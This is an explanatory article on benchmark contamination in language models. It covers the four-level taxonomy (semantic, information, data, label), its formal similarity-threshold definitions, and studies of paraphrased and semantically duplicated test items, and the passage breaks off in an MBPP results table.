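# Four levels of benchmark contamination in language models: semantic, information, data and label

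## What is benchmark contamination, and what are the four levels?

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model is exposed during training to a benchmark, or to material about it, in a way that distorts the model's score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Researchers compare models by how many items each one answers correctly. The correct answer to an item is its label, which may be a word such as "positive", a rating on a scale or the number that solves an arithmetic problem.

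Benchmarks usually have a training split, meant for models to learn from, and a test split, meant only for scoring. *DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on measuring contamination, uses three benchmarks that show the range. In SST-2, from 2013, models classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with about 67,300 sentences for training and 1,820 for testing. In LIAR2, from 2024, they rate short political statements on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true", with 18,400 statements for training and 2,300 for testing. GSM8K, from 2021, consists of grade-school math problems, 7,470 for training and 1,320 for testing.

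A test score is good evidence of a model's ability only if the test items are new to the model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe two students who both score 92 percent on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Nobody could tell from the scores alone which student had the key. Language models are harder still to judge because outsiders usually cannot inspect their training data.

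### How benchmark material gets into training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training. It processes a large body of text, the pre-training corpus, and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. These corpora have grown fast. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a web collection used to train several well-known models around 2020, holds about 156 billion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes four models that share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, roughly 140 times as many. That corpus mixes web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and nearly half of it is machine-generated.

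A corpus of 22 trillion tokens is too large to select by hand, so developers start from large scrapes of the public web, where most benchmarks can also be found. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, describe two ways that benchmarks get into these scrapes. Some benchmarks are made from web text. The IMDB dataset, for example, is a set of film reviews from the internet, so a scrape may pick up the original pages. Others reach the web after they are created, when someone uploads the files to a code-sharing site for easy access. According to Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, copies then spread through repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, which makes it hard to keep a new benchmark out of the next corpus even for a developer who tries.

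*Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024), the survey that introduced the four levels, treats contamination as less of a concern in fine-tuning than in pre-training. In fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on a particular task, using small datasets that they choose deliberately, so benchmark data is more likely to get in by accident during pre-training.

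Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation, to the test items of GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tasks. The lowest and highest match rates both came from QNLI, a dataset that pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia and asks whether the sentence answers it. C4 contained 1.8 percent of the questions and 53.6 percent of the sentences. Saying that a test item leaked can therefore be too coarse, because sometimes only part of it did.

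In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) searched the web for items from six multiple-choice benchmarks and checked whether the pages containing them were indexed by Common Crawl, the public web archive behind C4 and many other corpora. In the indexed pages, they found 1.1 percent of Winogrande, whose items people wrote from scratch, but 29.1 percent of MMLU and 45.8 percent of C-Eval, which both draw on academic tests. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a paper on exact search in very large text collections, reported that 12 of 24 widely used benchmarks had non-trivial overlap with three major corpora.

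Such counts show that test items were available to developers, but not that a given model trained on them, since developers filter what they scrape. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more direct evidence for a benchmark of 500 repair tasks taken from open-source software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models from different companies over as many as 15 turns per task, looking for signs of earlier exposure. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the task description and the fix, including line numbers, from little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

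### Leaks with and without the answers

Dodge and colleagues distinguished input-and-label contamination, in which the corpus contains both a test item and its answer, from input contamination, in which it contains only the item. They argued that input-and-label contamination makes a test set unsuitable for evaluation, because there is no longer a valid division between training and test data. They thought input contamination could also cause trouble, but were less definite about how much.

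In summarization, the label is a whole text, the reference summary. Dodge and colleagues found 15.5 percent of one summarization dataset's reference summaries in C4, and 24.9 percent of another's. A model trained on C4 could in principle produce those summaries by copying. The figures count summaries whether or not C4 also held the articles they summarize, so they are an imperfect measure of leaked article-summary pairs.

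Li and colleagues applied the same division to their multiple-choice benchmarks and found that the answer had usually leaked with the question. For MMLU, 24.3 percent of items appeared with their answers and 4.8 percent without. Their method may overstate this gap, because every search query included the correct answer, which favored pages that also included it. But the queries alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, which is also consistent with exam questions often being shared online with solutions.

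*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) still uses the two-way split, and defines contamination as any leakage of the evaluation data into the training data. By this definition, contamination occurs only if the training corpus contains something from the benchmark itself.

### The four levels

In their 2024 survey, Xu and colleagues define contamination as exposure to benchmark data during training that leads to distorted evaluation results. Unlike the definition that Ravaut and colleagues give, this one includes an effect on results. The difference matters for a benchmark like MMLU. Li and colleagues found over a quarter of it in Common Crawl, yet saw no consistent advantage for models on the leaked items. MMLU is contaminated under Ravaut and colleagues' definition, but under a strict reading of Xu and colleagues'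 definition it is contaminated only for models whose scores changed. Xu and colleagues do not hold to the strict reading themselves, since their levels describe kinds of exposure, each of which they expect to distort results.

The phrase "benchmark data" is also used broadly, since two of the four levels involve no test items, or only reworded ones.

In 2025, three of the survey's four authors and four new colleagues explained the levels by comparing the model to a student about to take a final exam. The table sets their comparison beside an invented example, in which a film-review benchmark has the test sentence "a tedious film that never finds its feet" with the label "negative".

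| Level | What the training text contains | What the student gets before the exam | In the film-review case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic (L1) | Content with the same or a closely related meaning | The exam questions in different wording | Another review that calls the same film slow and aimless |
| Information (L2) | Facts about the benchmark | A tip that most multiple-choice answers are C, or that the exam centers on chapter 3 | An article that gives the share of negative sentences in the benchmark |
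| Data (L3) | Test inputs without labels | The actual questions | The test sentence, with no verdict attached |
| Label (L4) | Test inputs with labels | The questions and the correct answers | The test sentence, marked "negative" |

The exam comparison is useful for remembering the levels, but the semantic level is much broader than it suggests. A student who receives reworded questions has, in effect, seen the exam. The 2024 survey also includes derivative content that typically shares a topic or a source with the benchmark, such as programming tutorials relevant to a coding benchmark's problems or background reading about COVID. A model that has learned from such reading that COVID was a worldwide infection may lean toward "negative" when it classifies the sentiment of posts about it. This is like a student reading a book about the exam's topic, which most teachers would call studying.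 The 2025 definition covers both cases because it includes content that is equivalent or "closely related" to benchmark items, with a similarity threshold to determine what is close enough to count.

The definition of the information level has also changed. The survey lists metadata, label distributions, the spread of items over time and outside reviews of the benchmark. The 2025 paper adds the benchmark's own training split, which is surprising because benchmark creators release training splits for models to learn from. Dodge and colleagues had already considered part of the problem in 2021. For classification tasks, they saw little harm in a corpus that contains training examples without labels, except when models are tested zero-shot or few-shot. Those tests are meant to measure how well a model does a task given no examples or only a handful, so a model that has seen thousands in pre-training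 doesn't meet their conditions.

The data and label levels are new names for input contamination and input-and-label contamination. The taxonomy added the two levels below them, semantic and information. By its definitions, a corpus could still contaminate a model even after a developer had removed every verbatim copy of the test questions.

Angulo and colleagues say the 2024 taxonomy sorts contamination by severity of exposure, and they propose sorting it by remedy instead. They ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the leak. It would have for both a verbatim test question and a paraphrase of one, so their scheme treats both as a single type. The documents from which someone wrote the question are a different case, because they were public before the benchmark existed. The four-level taxonomy instead groups the paraphrase with the source documents at the semantic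 level, separate from the verbatim copy. Neither arrangement is wrong, but the order of a severity scale needs justification, because severity is the reason for choosing these four levels over others. Angulo and colleagues also count answers that a model looks up while taking the test, whereas the four levels cover only training.

### Two claims about the order

According to the 2024 survey, contamination becomes more severe from the semantic level to the label level, but also easier to detect and prevent. At the semantic level, a model picks up biases toward particular topics, while at the label level it may memorize the answers. Developers can look for leaked test items by searching for matching text. GPT-3's developers treated a shared run of 13 words as a sign of contamination, and GPT-4's developers used a shared run of 50 characters. Such a search can miss a tutorial that explains how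 to solve a benchmark problem, because the tutorial may not repeat the problem's wording.

Both claims are plausible, but they are best taken as hypotheses. Xu and colleagues support them by reasoning about what each kind of exposure makes possible, without an experiment that compares the levels.

Testing the severity claim requires separating two meanings of "severity". It can mean closeness to full exposure of the benchmark, in which case the label level is the most severe by definition and there is nothing to test. It can also mean how much the contamination distorts the score, which is what readers of benchmark results care about. The order could easily fail in this second sense, partly because quantity matters. If a corpus contained three test items with their answers and ten thousand close paraphrases of the rest, it is far from obvious that the three would distort the score more. A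 fair comparison would have to hold the amount of exposure fixed, or at least report it, but the definitions of the levels don't mention amounts.

The detection claim assumes that someone can search the corpus. For many commercial models only the developer can, and outsiders have to infer exposure from the model's behavior, as OpenAI did with its competitors' models. Verbatim recall of a fix is strong evidence of exposure. But a model may be unable to recite an item it trained on, so failure to recite it is weak evidence of a clean corpus at any level, including the label level.

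If both claims hold, a string search can catch the leaks that distort scores most, and the leaks it misses are mild. If the severity claim fails, a model can still get badly inflated scores even if its training corpus passes every string search.

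## What do the formal definitions require at each level?

In *DCR*, Xu and colleagues restate the four levels as formulas that compare a training corpus with a benchmark. They begin with one ratio for contamination in general. Call the pre-training corpus D and the benchmark B, and write info(D) and info(B) for all the information that each contains. Then:

contamination = |info(D) ∩ info(B)| / |info(B)|

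The ratio is the amount of information that the corpus and the benchmark share, divided by the amount in the benchmark. A corpus that contained everything in the benchmark would have a ratio of 1. Adding text to a corpus can raise the ratio but never lower it, because new text cannot remove shared information.

Computing this ratio requires a way to count information, and "Donald Trump is the 47th President of the United States" might be one piece or several. The ratio also doesn't distinguish between very different leaks, since a test answer and the number of test items would both add to the numerator. Xu and colleagues consider the formula too general for assessing real models and follow it with a separate condition for each level.

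### The four conditions

Each of the four conditions holds if the corpus contains at least one text, d, whose similarity to some part of the benchmark, or to some fact about it, reaches a threshold θ.

| Level | What the training text must resemble | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic (L1) | A benchmark item b | SemSim(d, b) ≥ θ₁ |
| Information (L2) | A piece of information i about the benchmark | InfoSim(d, i) ≥ θ₂ |
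| Data (L3) | A test input b, without its label | DataSim(d, b) ≥ θ₃ |
| Label (L4) | A benchmark item b with its label | DataSim(d, b) ≥ θ₄, and d has the same label as b |

SemSim stands for closeness in meaning, InfoSim for similarity in informational content and DataSim for similarity between two data samples. Xu and colleagues don't specify these functions or give any threshold values, so anyone applying the conditions has to choose both. They also don't say how long a text d is. This matters because a long web page may contain a test item word for word yet barely resemble it as a whole.

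Cosine similarity between embeddings is the obvious candidate measure for the semantic level. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Each list can be treated as a direction in space, and the cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. A string comparison would be enough for the data and label levels. The information level is harder, because a fact such as "70 percent of the labels are neutral" can appear in a sentence, a table or a chart caption. The most practical choice may be to use a language model to check whether each text contains the fact.

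Definitions commonly leave the matching function open. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on detection and wrote a single definition to cover them. Under this definition, a model has seen a test item if some training text matches it, and researchers decide what counts as a match. Their choices include exact matching, fuzzy matching, metrics designed for scoring generated text, and a second language model as judge. This flexibility suits a survey but is more of a problem for a taxonomy, where the choice of function and threshold also determines which level a text belongs to.

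### One test item and five training texts

Suppose a fact-checking benchmark such as LIAR2 contains the statement "Donald Trump is the 47th President of the United States", with the label "true". *SSA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on contamination in fake-news detection, illustrates the levels with five training texts, one of which is uncontaminated. The table shows which of the four conditions each text meets, assuming sensible functions and thresholds. It also gives the number of the test item's nine distinct words that each text contains, as a crude measure of similarity.

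| Training text | Shared words | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "North Korea attempted to fire a missile Sunday, but it blew up within seconds" | 0 | No | No | No | No |
| "Kamala Harris lost the 2024 US election" | 1 | Disputable | No | No | No |
| A description of LIAR2 as a benchmark of about 23,000 items labeled by fact-checkers | 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| The test item itself | 9 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
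| The test item inside a sentence calling it true | 9 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The missile report is unrelated to who is president, so it meets no condition for this item. But the conditions apply to the whole benchmark. If another statement in LIAR2 concerned North Korean missile tests, the same report could meet the semantic condition. The *DCR* experiments include general news articles in the semantic-level material for LIAR2.

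Xu and colleagues give the Harris sentence as their example of semantic contamination. They argue that a model could learn the fact stated in the test item from this sentence without any token overlap (the two sentences share only the word "the"). The inference also requires knowing that Trump was Harris's opponent, that the winner of the election becomes president, and that Joe Biden, the president at the time, was the 46th. Given that background, the sentence is strong evidence for the test item.

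Similarity scores are a poor guide to evidence of this kind. The Harris sentence shares fewer words with the test item than the description of LIAR2 does. The sentence "Joe Biden is the 46th President of the United States" shares six of the nine words with the test item, and an embedding model would probably also place it closer than the Harris sentence, since it has the same form and topic. But it doesn't indicate who came after Biden. A threshold low enough to catch the Harris sentence would therefore probably also catch the Biden sentence and a lot of other writing about American politics.

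Comparing an item with one text at a time can also miss relevant information. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied claims that fact-checkers reviewed in late 2025. One was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. A model can reject this claim by combining two older facts, his birth in 2006 and the minimum age of 30 for senators. Neither fact is enough alone, and a page about the age rule may look nothing like the claim, so a search for single matching texts could miss both.

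He and colleagues got around this by having each model write a fact-checking article about the claim, then measuring how closely the evidence in it matched the evidence in a human fact-checker's article. Both articles on Barron Trump gave his birth date and the age rule, so the match was easy to find. The method shows what a model can produce from memory, but it cannot identify the training texts behind it.

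The two texts that contain the test item are simpler, though the difference between them is small. The bare sentence has no label attached, so it fails the label condition. But a news article that contains the sentence presents it as true, which is close to giving the answer in a true-or-false task. The formula has no rule for deciding whether this counts as an answer. This problem doesn't arise for GSM8K, where a math question can appear without any hint of its solution.

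The label condition also requires the label to be correct. If the last text had called the statement false, it would count only as a data-level leak. A model trained on it might get the item wrong, which would also distort the score, but by lowering it.

### Three nested levels and one that stands apart

A verbatim copy of a test item has the same meaning as the item, so it meets both the data and semantic conditions. If it also has the correct label, it meets the label condition. Three of the levels are therefore nested, because every label-level text is also a data-level text, and every data-level text is also a semantic-level text. Xu and colleagues already allowed for this in 2024 by including "identical" content in their semantic level.

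For near copies, whether the levels nest depends on the thresholds. If θ₄ is lower than θ₃, a loosely matching text with the right label can meet the label condition while failing the data condition. A text can also pass a string comparison but fail a good test of meaning, because adding "not" to a test item reverses its meaning while barely changing its wording.

The information level is not nested with the other three because its condition compares training texts with facts about the benchmark. A text can meet that condition alone, as the description of LIAR2 does, or meet all four, as a research paper would if it described LIAR2 and printed some test statements with their labels. The semantic, data and label levels have a natural order because each adds a requirement to the one before. The definitions give no similar reason to place the information level between the semantic and data levels,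 so its rank in the claimed rise in severity from L1 to L4 has to rest on evidence about scores.

Nesting also complicates experiments. Measuring the effect of the semantic level by itself requires excluding verbatim copies, but the semantic condition includes them because it sets no upper limit on similarity. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes one solution. The developers of this computer security model searched for semantic matches with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.95 and relied on exact matching for anything more similar.

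The 2025 definition added the benchmark's training split to the information level. It fits badly there because a training example is part of the benchmark, unlike a statement about LIAR2, which only describes it. The formulas also allow the training split into other levels. Only the data condition refers specifically to the test set. The semantic and label conditions refer to B, the whole benchmark, so on a literal reading a labeled training example in the corpus is a label-level leak. The written definition limits the label level to the test set, which is almost certainly what Xu and colleagues intended. In their experiments, they built the data-level material from the training splits, which also departs from the definitions.

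The definitions changed in two other ways between 2024 and 2025. The survey's semantic level depends partly on where content comes from, whereas the 2025 formula depends only on resemblance. A tutorial based on a benchmark problem could therefore fall outside the formula if its text differs enough from the original. The survey also describes the label level as "complete exposure" of the benchmark data, including labels, whereas the formula requires only one labeled item.

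### One match is enough

Each condition requires only that one matching text exist, so a single ten-word sentence in a corpus of 22 trillion tokens can put a benchmark at the data level. Fu and colleagues distinguish partial contamination, in which a model has been exposed to at least one item of a dataset, from full contamination, in which it has been exposed to every item. The data and label conditions correspond to partial contamination. LIAR2 would therefore be classified the same way whether one or all of its 2,300 test statements leaked, although memorizing one answer could raise a model's accuracy by at most about 0.04 percentage points.

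The semantic condition is especially easy to meet. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, meaning texts that pose the same task as a test item, or a broader task that includes it, in different words. They found at least one for every problem they checked in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. A large corpus will usually meet the semantic condition for a popular benchmark, so a developer learns very little from knowing that it does.

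Dividing the number of test items that have a matching text by the total number of test items would be more informative. This would restore the proportion in the original ratio and resemble the percentages of leaked test items that Dodge and colleagues and Li and colleagues reported. However, an item that appears once in the corpus would still count as much as one that appears a thousand times.

Xu and colleagues score models in *DCR* by questioning them, not by applying the four conditions. For each level, they ask a model a series of questions, judge by hand whether each answer shows contamination, and take the share that do as the score. One suggested question for the semantic level is whether Trump is or was president, and a model whose answer shows familiarity with the subject counts as contaminated on that question. This method avoids searching the training corpus, which outsiders can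 seldom do. When Fu and colleagues checked the ten leading models on a public ranking in October 2024, none had disclosed its training data. But the scores in *DCR* don't test the formulas, and the person judging the answers still applies an unstated threshold.

### How much the threshold decides

The sentence "Donald Trump is the 45th President of the United States" was true from 2017 to 2021. It shares eight of the nine words (89 percent) with the test item. If DataSim were the share of matching words, the older sentence would count as a data-level leak with θ₃ at 0.85 but not at 0.9. If a fact-checker had marked it "true" in 2018, a θ₄ of 0.85 would make it a label-level leak, even though it is a different statement about a different term of office.

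Real measures have the same sensitivity. *Infini-gram mini*, for example, sorts items by the share of their 50-character strings that occur in a corpus. It counts an item as "suspicious" from 20 percent and "dirty" from 80 percent, so a small change in either threshold reclassifies the items near it. Short items are an exception. The Trump statement has 55 characters, and only one of its 50-character strings starts at the beginning of a word, so its share is either 0 or 100 percent.

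He and colleagues used human judgments to justify their choice of threshold. Two annotators with expertise in journalism or fact-checking judged whether 180 claims were contaminated. The team then tried cosine similarity thresholds from 0 to 1 and kept the one at which the automatic classification agreed best with the annotators, about 0.6. At that threshold, agreement was 75.6 percent with one embedding model and 82.2 percent with another.

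Their results also varied with the similarity function. For GPT-5.2, a measure based largely on matching words flagged 22 percent of the claims from late 2025, while both embedding models flagged about 39 percent. The choice of function also reversed a comparison between models. The word-based measure flagged more claims for GPT-4o-Mini than for GPT-5.2 (33 percent against 22), while one of the embedding models flagged slightly more for GPT-5.2 (39 percent against 36).

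A threshold that works for one subject may fail for another. The developers of the security model raised theirs to 0.8 because texts about computer security share so much vocabulary that they look alike by default. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that only 60 to 85 percent of their sampled matches above 0.8 were true duplicates. Any usable value of θ₁ would have to be stated with the embedding model and the kind of benchmark it was tested on.

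### Thresholds on the model's prediction

The four conditions refer to the corpus and the benchmark but not to the model. A small model that learned nothing from a leaked item therefore gets the same classification as a large one that memorized it. In *SSA*, Xu and colleagues instead define two kinds of semantic-level contamination in fake-news detection by how much prior knowledge changes a model's prediction.

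Entity contamination concerns knowledge about a person, place or organization. Let x be a news item that mentions an entity e, such as Trump, and let K(e) be what the model learned about that entity in training. P is the probability that the model gives to a label y. Contamination occurs if:

|P(y | x, K(e)) − P(y | x, ¬K(e))| > τ

The first probability comes from the model as it is, and the second from the same model without its knowledge of the entity. Suppose a model gives the Trump statement a 0.9 probability of being true, and would have given it 0.6 if it had never learned anything about Trump. The difference is 0.3, which counts as contamination if τ is 0.2 but not if τ is 0.4. Xu and colleagues give no value for τ, so anyone using this definition also has to choose a threshold.

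Fact contamination has the same form. Here x is an item that refers to a fact f, and C(f) means that the fact occurred in the training corpus:

|P(y | x, C(f)) − P(y | x, ¬C(f))| > δ

These definitions handle the Harris sentence better than a similarity score can. If learning that Harris lost shifts the model's prediction by more than δ, the model is contaminated, however little the wording overlaps with the test item. A fact that leaves the prediction unchanged doesn't count, even if the text containing it looks very similar. The vertical bars around the difference mean that its direction doesn't matter. A model that has read many false claims about a politician might lean toward "false" whenever the name comes up and so do worse on true statements, which also counts as entity contamination.

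The second probability in each formula is hard to measure, and Xu and colleagues call it "hypothetical" in the entity case. A model either has the knowledge or lacks it, so nobody can observe both probabilities in the same model. The direct solution is to train a second model on the same corpus with the fact removed. Full pre-training is already too expensive for most researchers, and removing the fact is also hard. The result of the 2024 election appears in news reports, encyclopedia entries and many passing remarks, including some that only imply it. Finding them all requires a rule for deciding which texts contain the fact, so researchers must again choose a similarity function and a threshold.

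Removing an entity would be harder still. A model that had never learned anything about Trump would lack much of the past decade of American politics, so its predictions could change for many reasons besides his name.

Researchers can instead add a fact to an existing model's training and measure the change. The comparison is clean only if the model's earlier training data didn't contain the fact. Xu and colleagues used several Qwen2.5 models, whose training corpus is not public, so they could not verify this.

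One practical way to detect contamination is to replace the names in a claim with invented ones, add a sentence of background, and check whether the same model's prediction changes. For example, a claim about what Trump wants for American AI becomes the same claim about "Wannetta", with a note that Wannetta is an American politician. Placeholders such as "Variable 1" were also considered, but they made models more inclined to call a claim fake.

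The substitution works only if the claim remains equally true of the invented person, and for many claims it doesn't. For example, "Rylan Thorne is the 47th President of the United States", which uses another of the paper's invented names, is false, but the procedure would keep the original label, "true". A model that changed its prediction to "false" would be right, but the procedure would treat the change as a sign of contamination. Background describing Thorne as the president would avoid this problem but give away the answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even extensive manual review cannot guarantee that a swap preserves a claim's meaning.

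## Can a model gain from a benchmark's content without seeing its wording?

GSM8K contains a question about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily income. The semantic level covers three kinds of training text that might help:

- a rewording or translation of the question
- a question with a different story and different numbers but the same steps, such as one about a baker who sells the loaves her family doesn't eat
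- a text on the same topic, such as an article about selling eggs at farmers' markets

Xu and colleagues put three kinds of text at one level: rewordings of test questions, texts that pose the same problem, and texts that share only the topic. These affect scores differently. In some experiments, rewordings raised a score almost as much as the test questions themselves. Texts that pose the same problem can also raise scores, sometimes even on test questions they don't match. There is much less evidence that sharing a topic is enough to raise scores.

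### Reworded and translated questions

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a strong language model to reword the test items of three benchmarks. If a detection tool, such as a search for shared runs of words, still flagged an item, the model reworded it again. They then fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the reworded items and tested these models on the originals. One of the benchmarks, HumanEval, has 164 short programming tasks. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the models with 13 billion parameters.

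| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After training on reworded items | After training on translated items | After training on the test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) | 100 |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (from Python to C) | 100 |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | – | 100 |

On HumanEval, the small model trained on rewordings beat GPT-4, which scored 67.0 percent. Training on Chinese versions of MMLU questions also raised accuracy on the English originals, although the two versions share almost no text. Training on programs translated into C helped much less.

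These results are close to a worst case. The models trained only on reworded test items, and they went through the MMLU ones 16 times. Yang and colleagues also tested the models only on items whose rewordings had been in the training data, so we can't tell from the results whether scores on the rest of a benchmark would have improved too.

Rewordings also get into training data by accident. Yang and colleagues used an embedding search to find the training texts most similar to each test item, then used GPT-4 to judge whether any was a rewording. In MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, they found that the training split contained rewordings of 79 test problems. For example, one test problem is to count the three-digit positive integers that are multiples of 11, and its rewording in the training split is to count those divisible by 11.

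Other pairs were harder to classify. In GSM8K, a training question and a test question are both about someone who will one day be half as old as one person and twice as old as another. The names and ages differ, but the solution steps are the same. Yang and colleagues thought that training on such pairs could distort scores, but left open whether this counts as contamination.

### Different questions with the same solution

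The two age questions would be semantic duplicates under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, because learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

Semantic duplicates can have completely different wording. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. A task in Olmo 3's training data is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the MBPP task into a special case of the training task.

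Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, which made a search for such pairs possible. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a random 1 percent of the pre-training data and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model ranked the texts by cosine similarity to each test item. For MBPP and 468 programming problems from the competition site CodeForces, Gemini 3 Flash then judged 100 texts per item from each of five training datasets, all from the 0.1 percent most similar to the item. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that Flash flagged.

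The share of true duplicates was below 1 percent at cosine similarities under about 0.35. It rose sharply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60 to 85 percent above 0.8. Every MBPP task and 75.9 percent of the CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate.

A language model sorted 2,350 of the duplicate pairs by form. The largest group, with 63 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs, consisted of problems that looked different but whose solutions used the same algorithm. Only about 27 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 30 percent of the MBPP pairs were near-verbatim copies, paraphrases or translations into another human or programming language.

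Spiesberger and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with their own on 190 pairs. The judge identified at least 96 percent of the pairs that posed the same task. But when the training task was a more general version of the test task, it missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5 percent of the MBPP pairs. It also wrongly labeled up to 5.5 percent of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

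Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, because the judge missed more pairs than it wrongly accepted and the search covered little of the pre-training data. This is reasonable for the share of pairs that are duplicates, but less so for the share of test items with at least one duplicate. The judge accepted 4.5 percent of unrelated MBPP pairs. If those errors were independent, an item with no real duplicates among 100 candidates would have a 99 percent chance of at least one false match. Gemini 3 Pro's recheck must have removed some of these false matches.

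The closest match alone was a duplicate for about 90 percent of the MBPP tasks, so that result doesn't depend on the judge being right about many weaker candidates. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4 percent of the problems, so the 75.9 percent figure relies more on those judgments.

It is also unclear how much a duplicate of a very simple task matters. One MBPP task is to calculate the volume of a sphere, which almost any large collection of code will contain. The matching function in Olmo 3's data gets the volume wrong because its programming language rounds 4/3 down to 1. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for finding contamination in coding data, which leaves out tasks with only basic operations because tutorials and textbooks repeat them everywhere. This step removed 18.6 percent of the pairs that the system would otherwise have reported.

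Standard decontamination catches very few semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tested several model developers' published methods on the duplicates they had found. The most effective, GPT-4's search for shared strings of 50 characters, caught 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3 percent of the MBPP ones. All the methods together caught 10.9 and 0.6 percent. The figures might be higher for a raw corpus, since the Olmo 3 team had already removed texts that matched benchmark items by wording, but Olmo 3 was trained on the duplicates that remained.

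### Fine-tuning on duplicates

Duplicates found in a corpus may not have raised a model's scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured their effect. They split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of the items in one half (the seen items), and tested it on the original items of both halves. Language models produced the semantic duplicates, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked answers for Olmo 3 to learn from.

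They also tested each model on a control, a related benchmark for which they had made no duplicates. If accuracy rises on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalization. The model has improved on new items from the benchmark but not on the broader skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The experiment uses 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, each with two suspects. The benchmark's creators generated every story from a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity. For the semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues generated new stories from the same trees, either unchanged or with changes to one or more branches that don't affect the answer. The next three tables show percentages of correct answers.

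| Training material | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | TrueDetective (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New story, same tree | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| New story, one branch changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| New story, several branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |

Every kind of duplicate raised Olmo 3's accuracy by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, including the half it had not seen. Memorized answers cannot explain the gain on the unseen half. The model seems to have learned how to solve the type of mystery in MuSR.

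The quality of the worked answers also affected scores. In a shorter run, models trained on Claude Opus 4.5's answers reached 86 to 87 percent, while those trained on answers from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini reached about 82 percent. Some of the gain therefore probably came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, which a duplicate on an ordinary web page wouldn't provide.

Accuracy on TrueDetective, the control, stayed flat, but TrueDetective is a poor control for Olmo 3. The model scored 28 percent before fine-tuning, and guessing would score about 24. A benchmark this hard for the model might not show a real improvement in solving mysteries.

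ZebraLogic has 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to fill in a grid. Its duplicates were paraphrases, puzzles with reordered clues, puzzles with new categories (such as shapes instead of colors) and combinations of these.

| Training material | ZebraLogic, seen half | ZebraLogic, unseen half | ARC-Challenge (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
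| Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Reordered, new categories | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| Reordered, paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| All three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |

Only the exact duplicates clearly helped, and making all three changes at once lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their worked answers too unlike the test. If so, practice on one puzzle may not help a model solve a logically identical one. The paper's definition of a duplicate is based on the problems themselves, and a given model may not be able to exploit the match.

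The ZebraLogic results are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the benchmark in its reinforcement learning data. The Olmo 3 team has since corrected the error. The control is also weak, since ARC-Challenge consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles.

For MBPP, the semantic duplicates were reworded tasks with new Python solutions.

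| Training material | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
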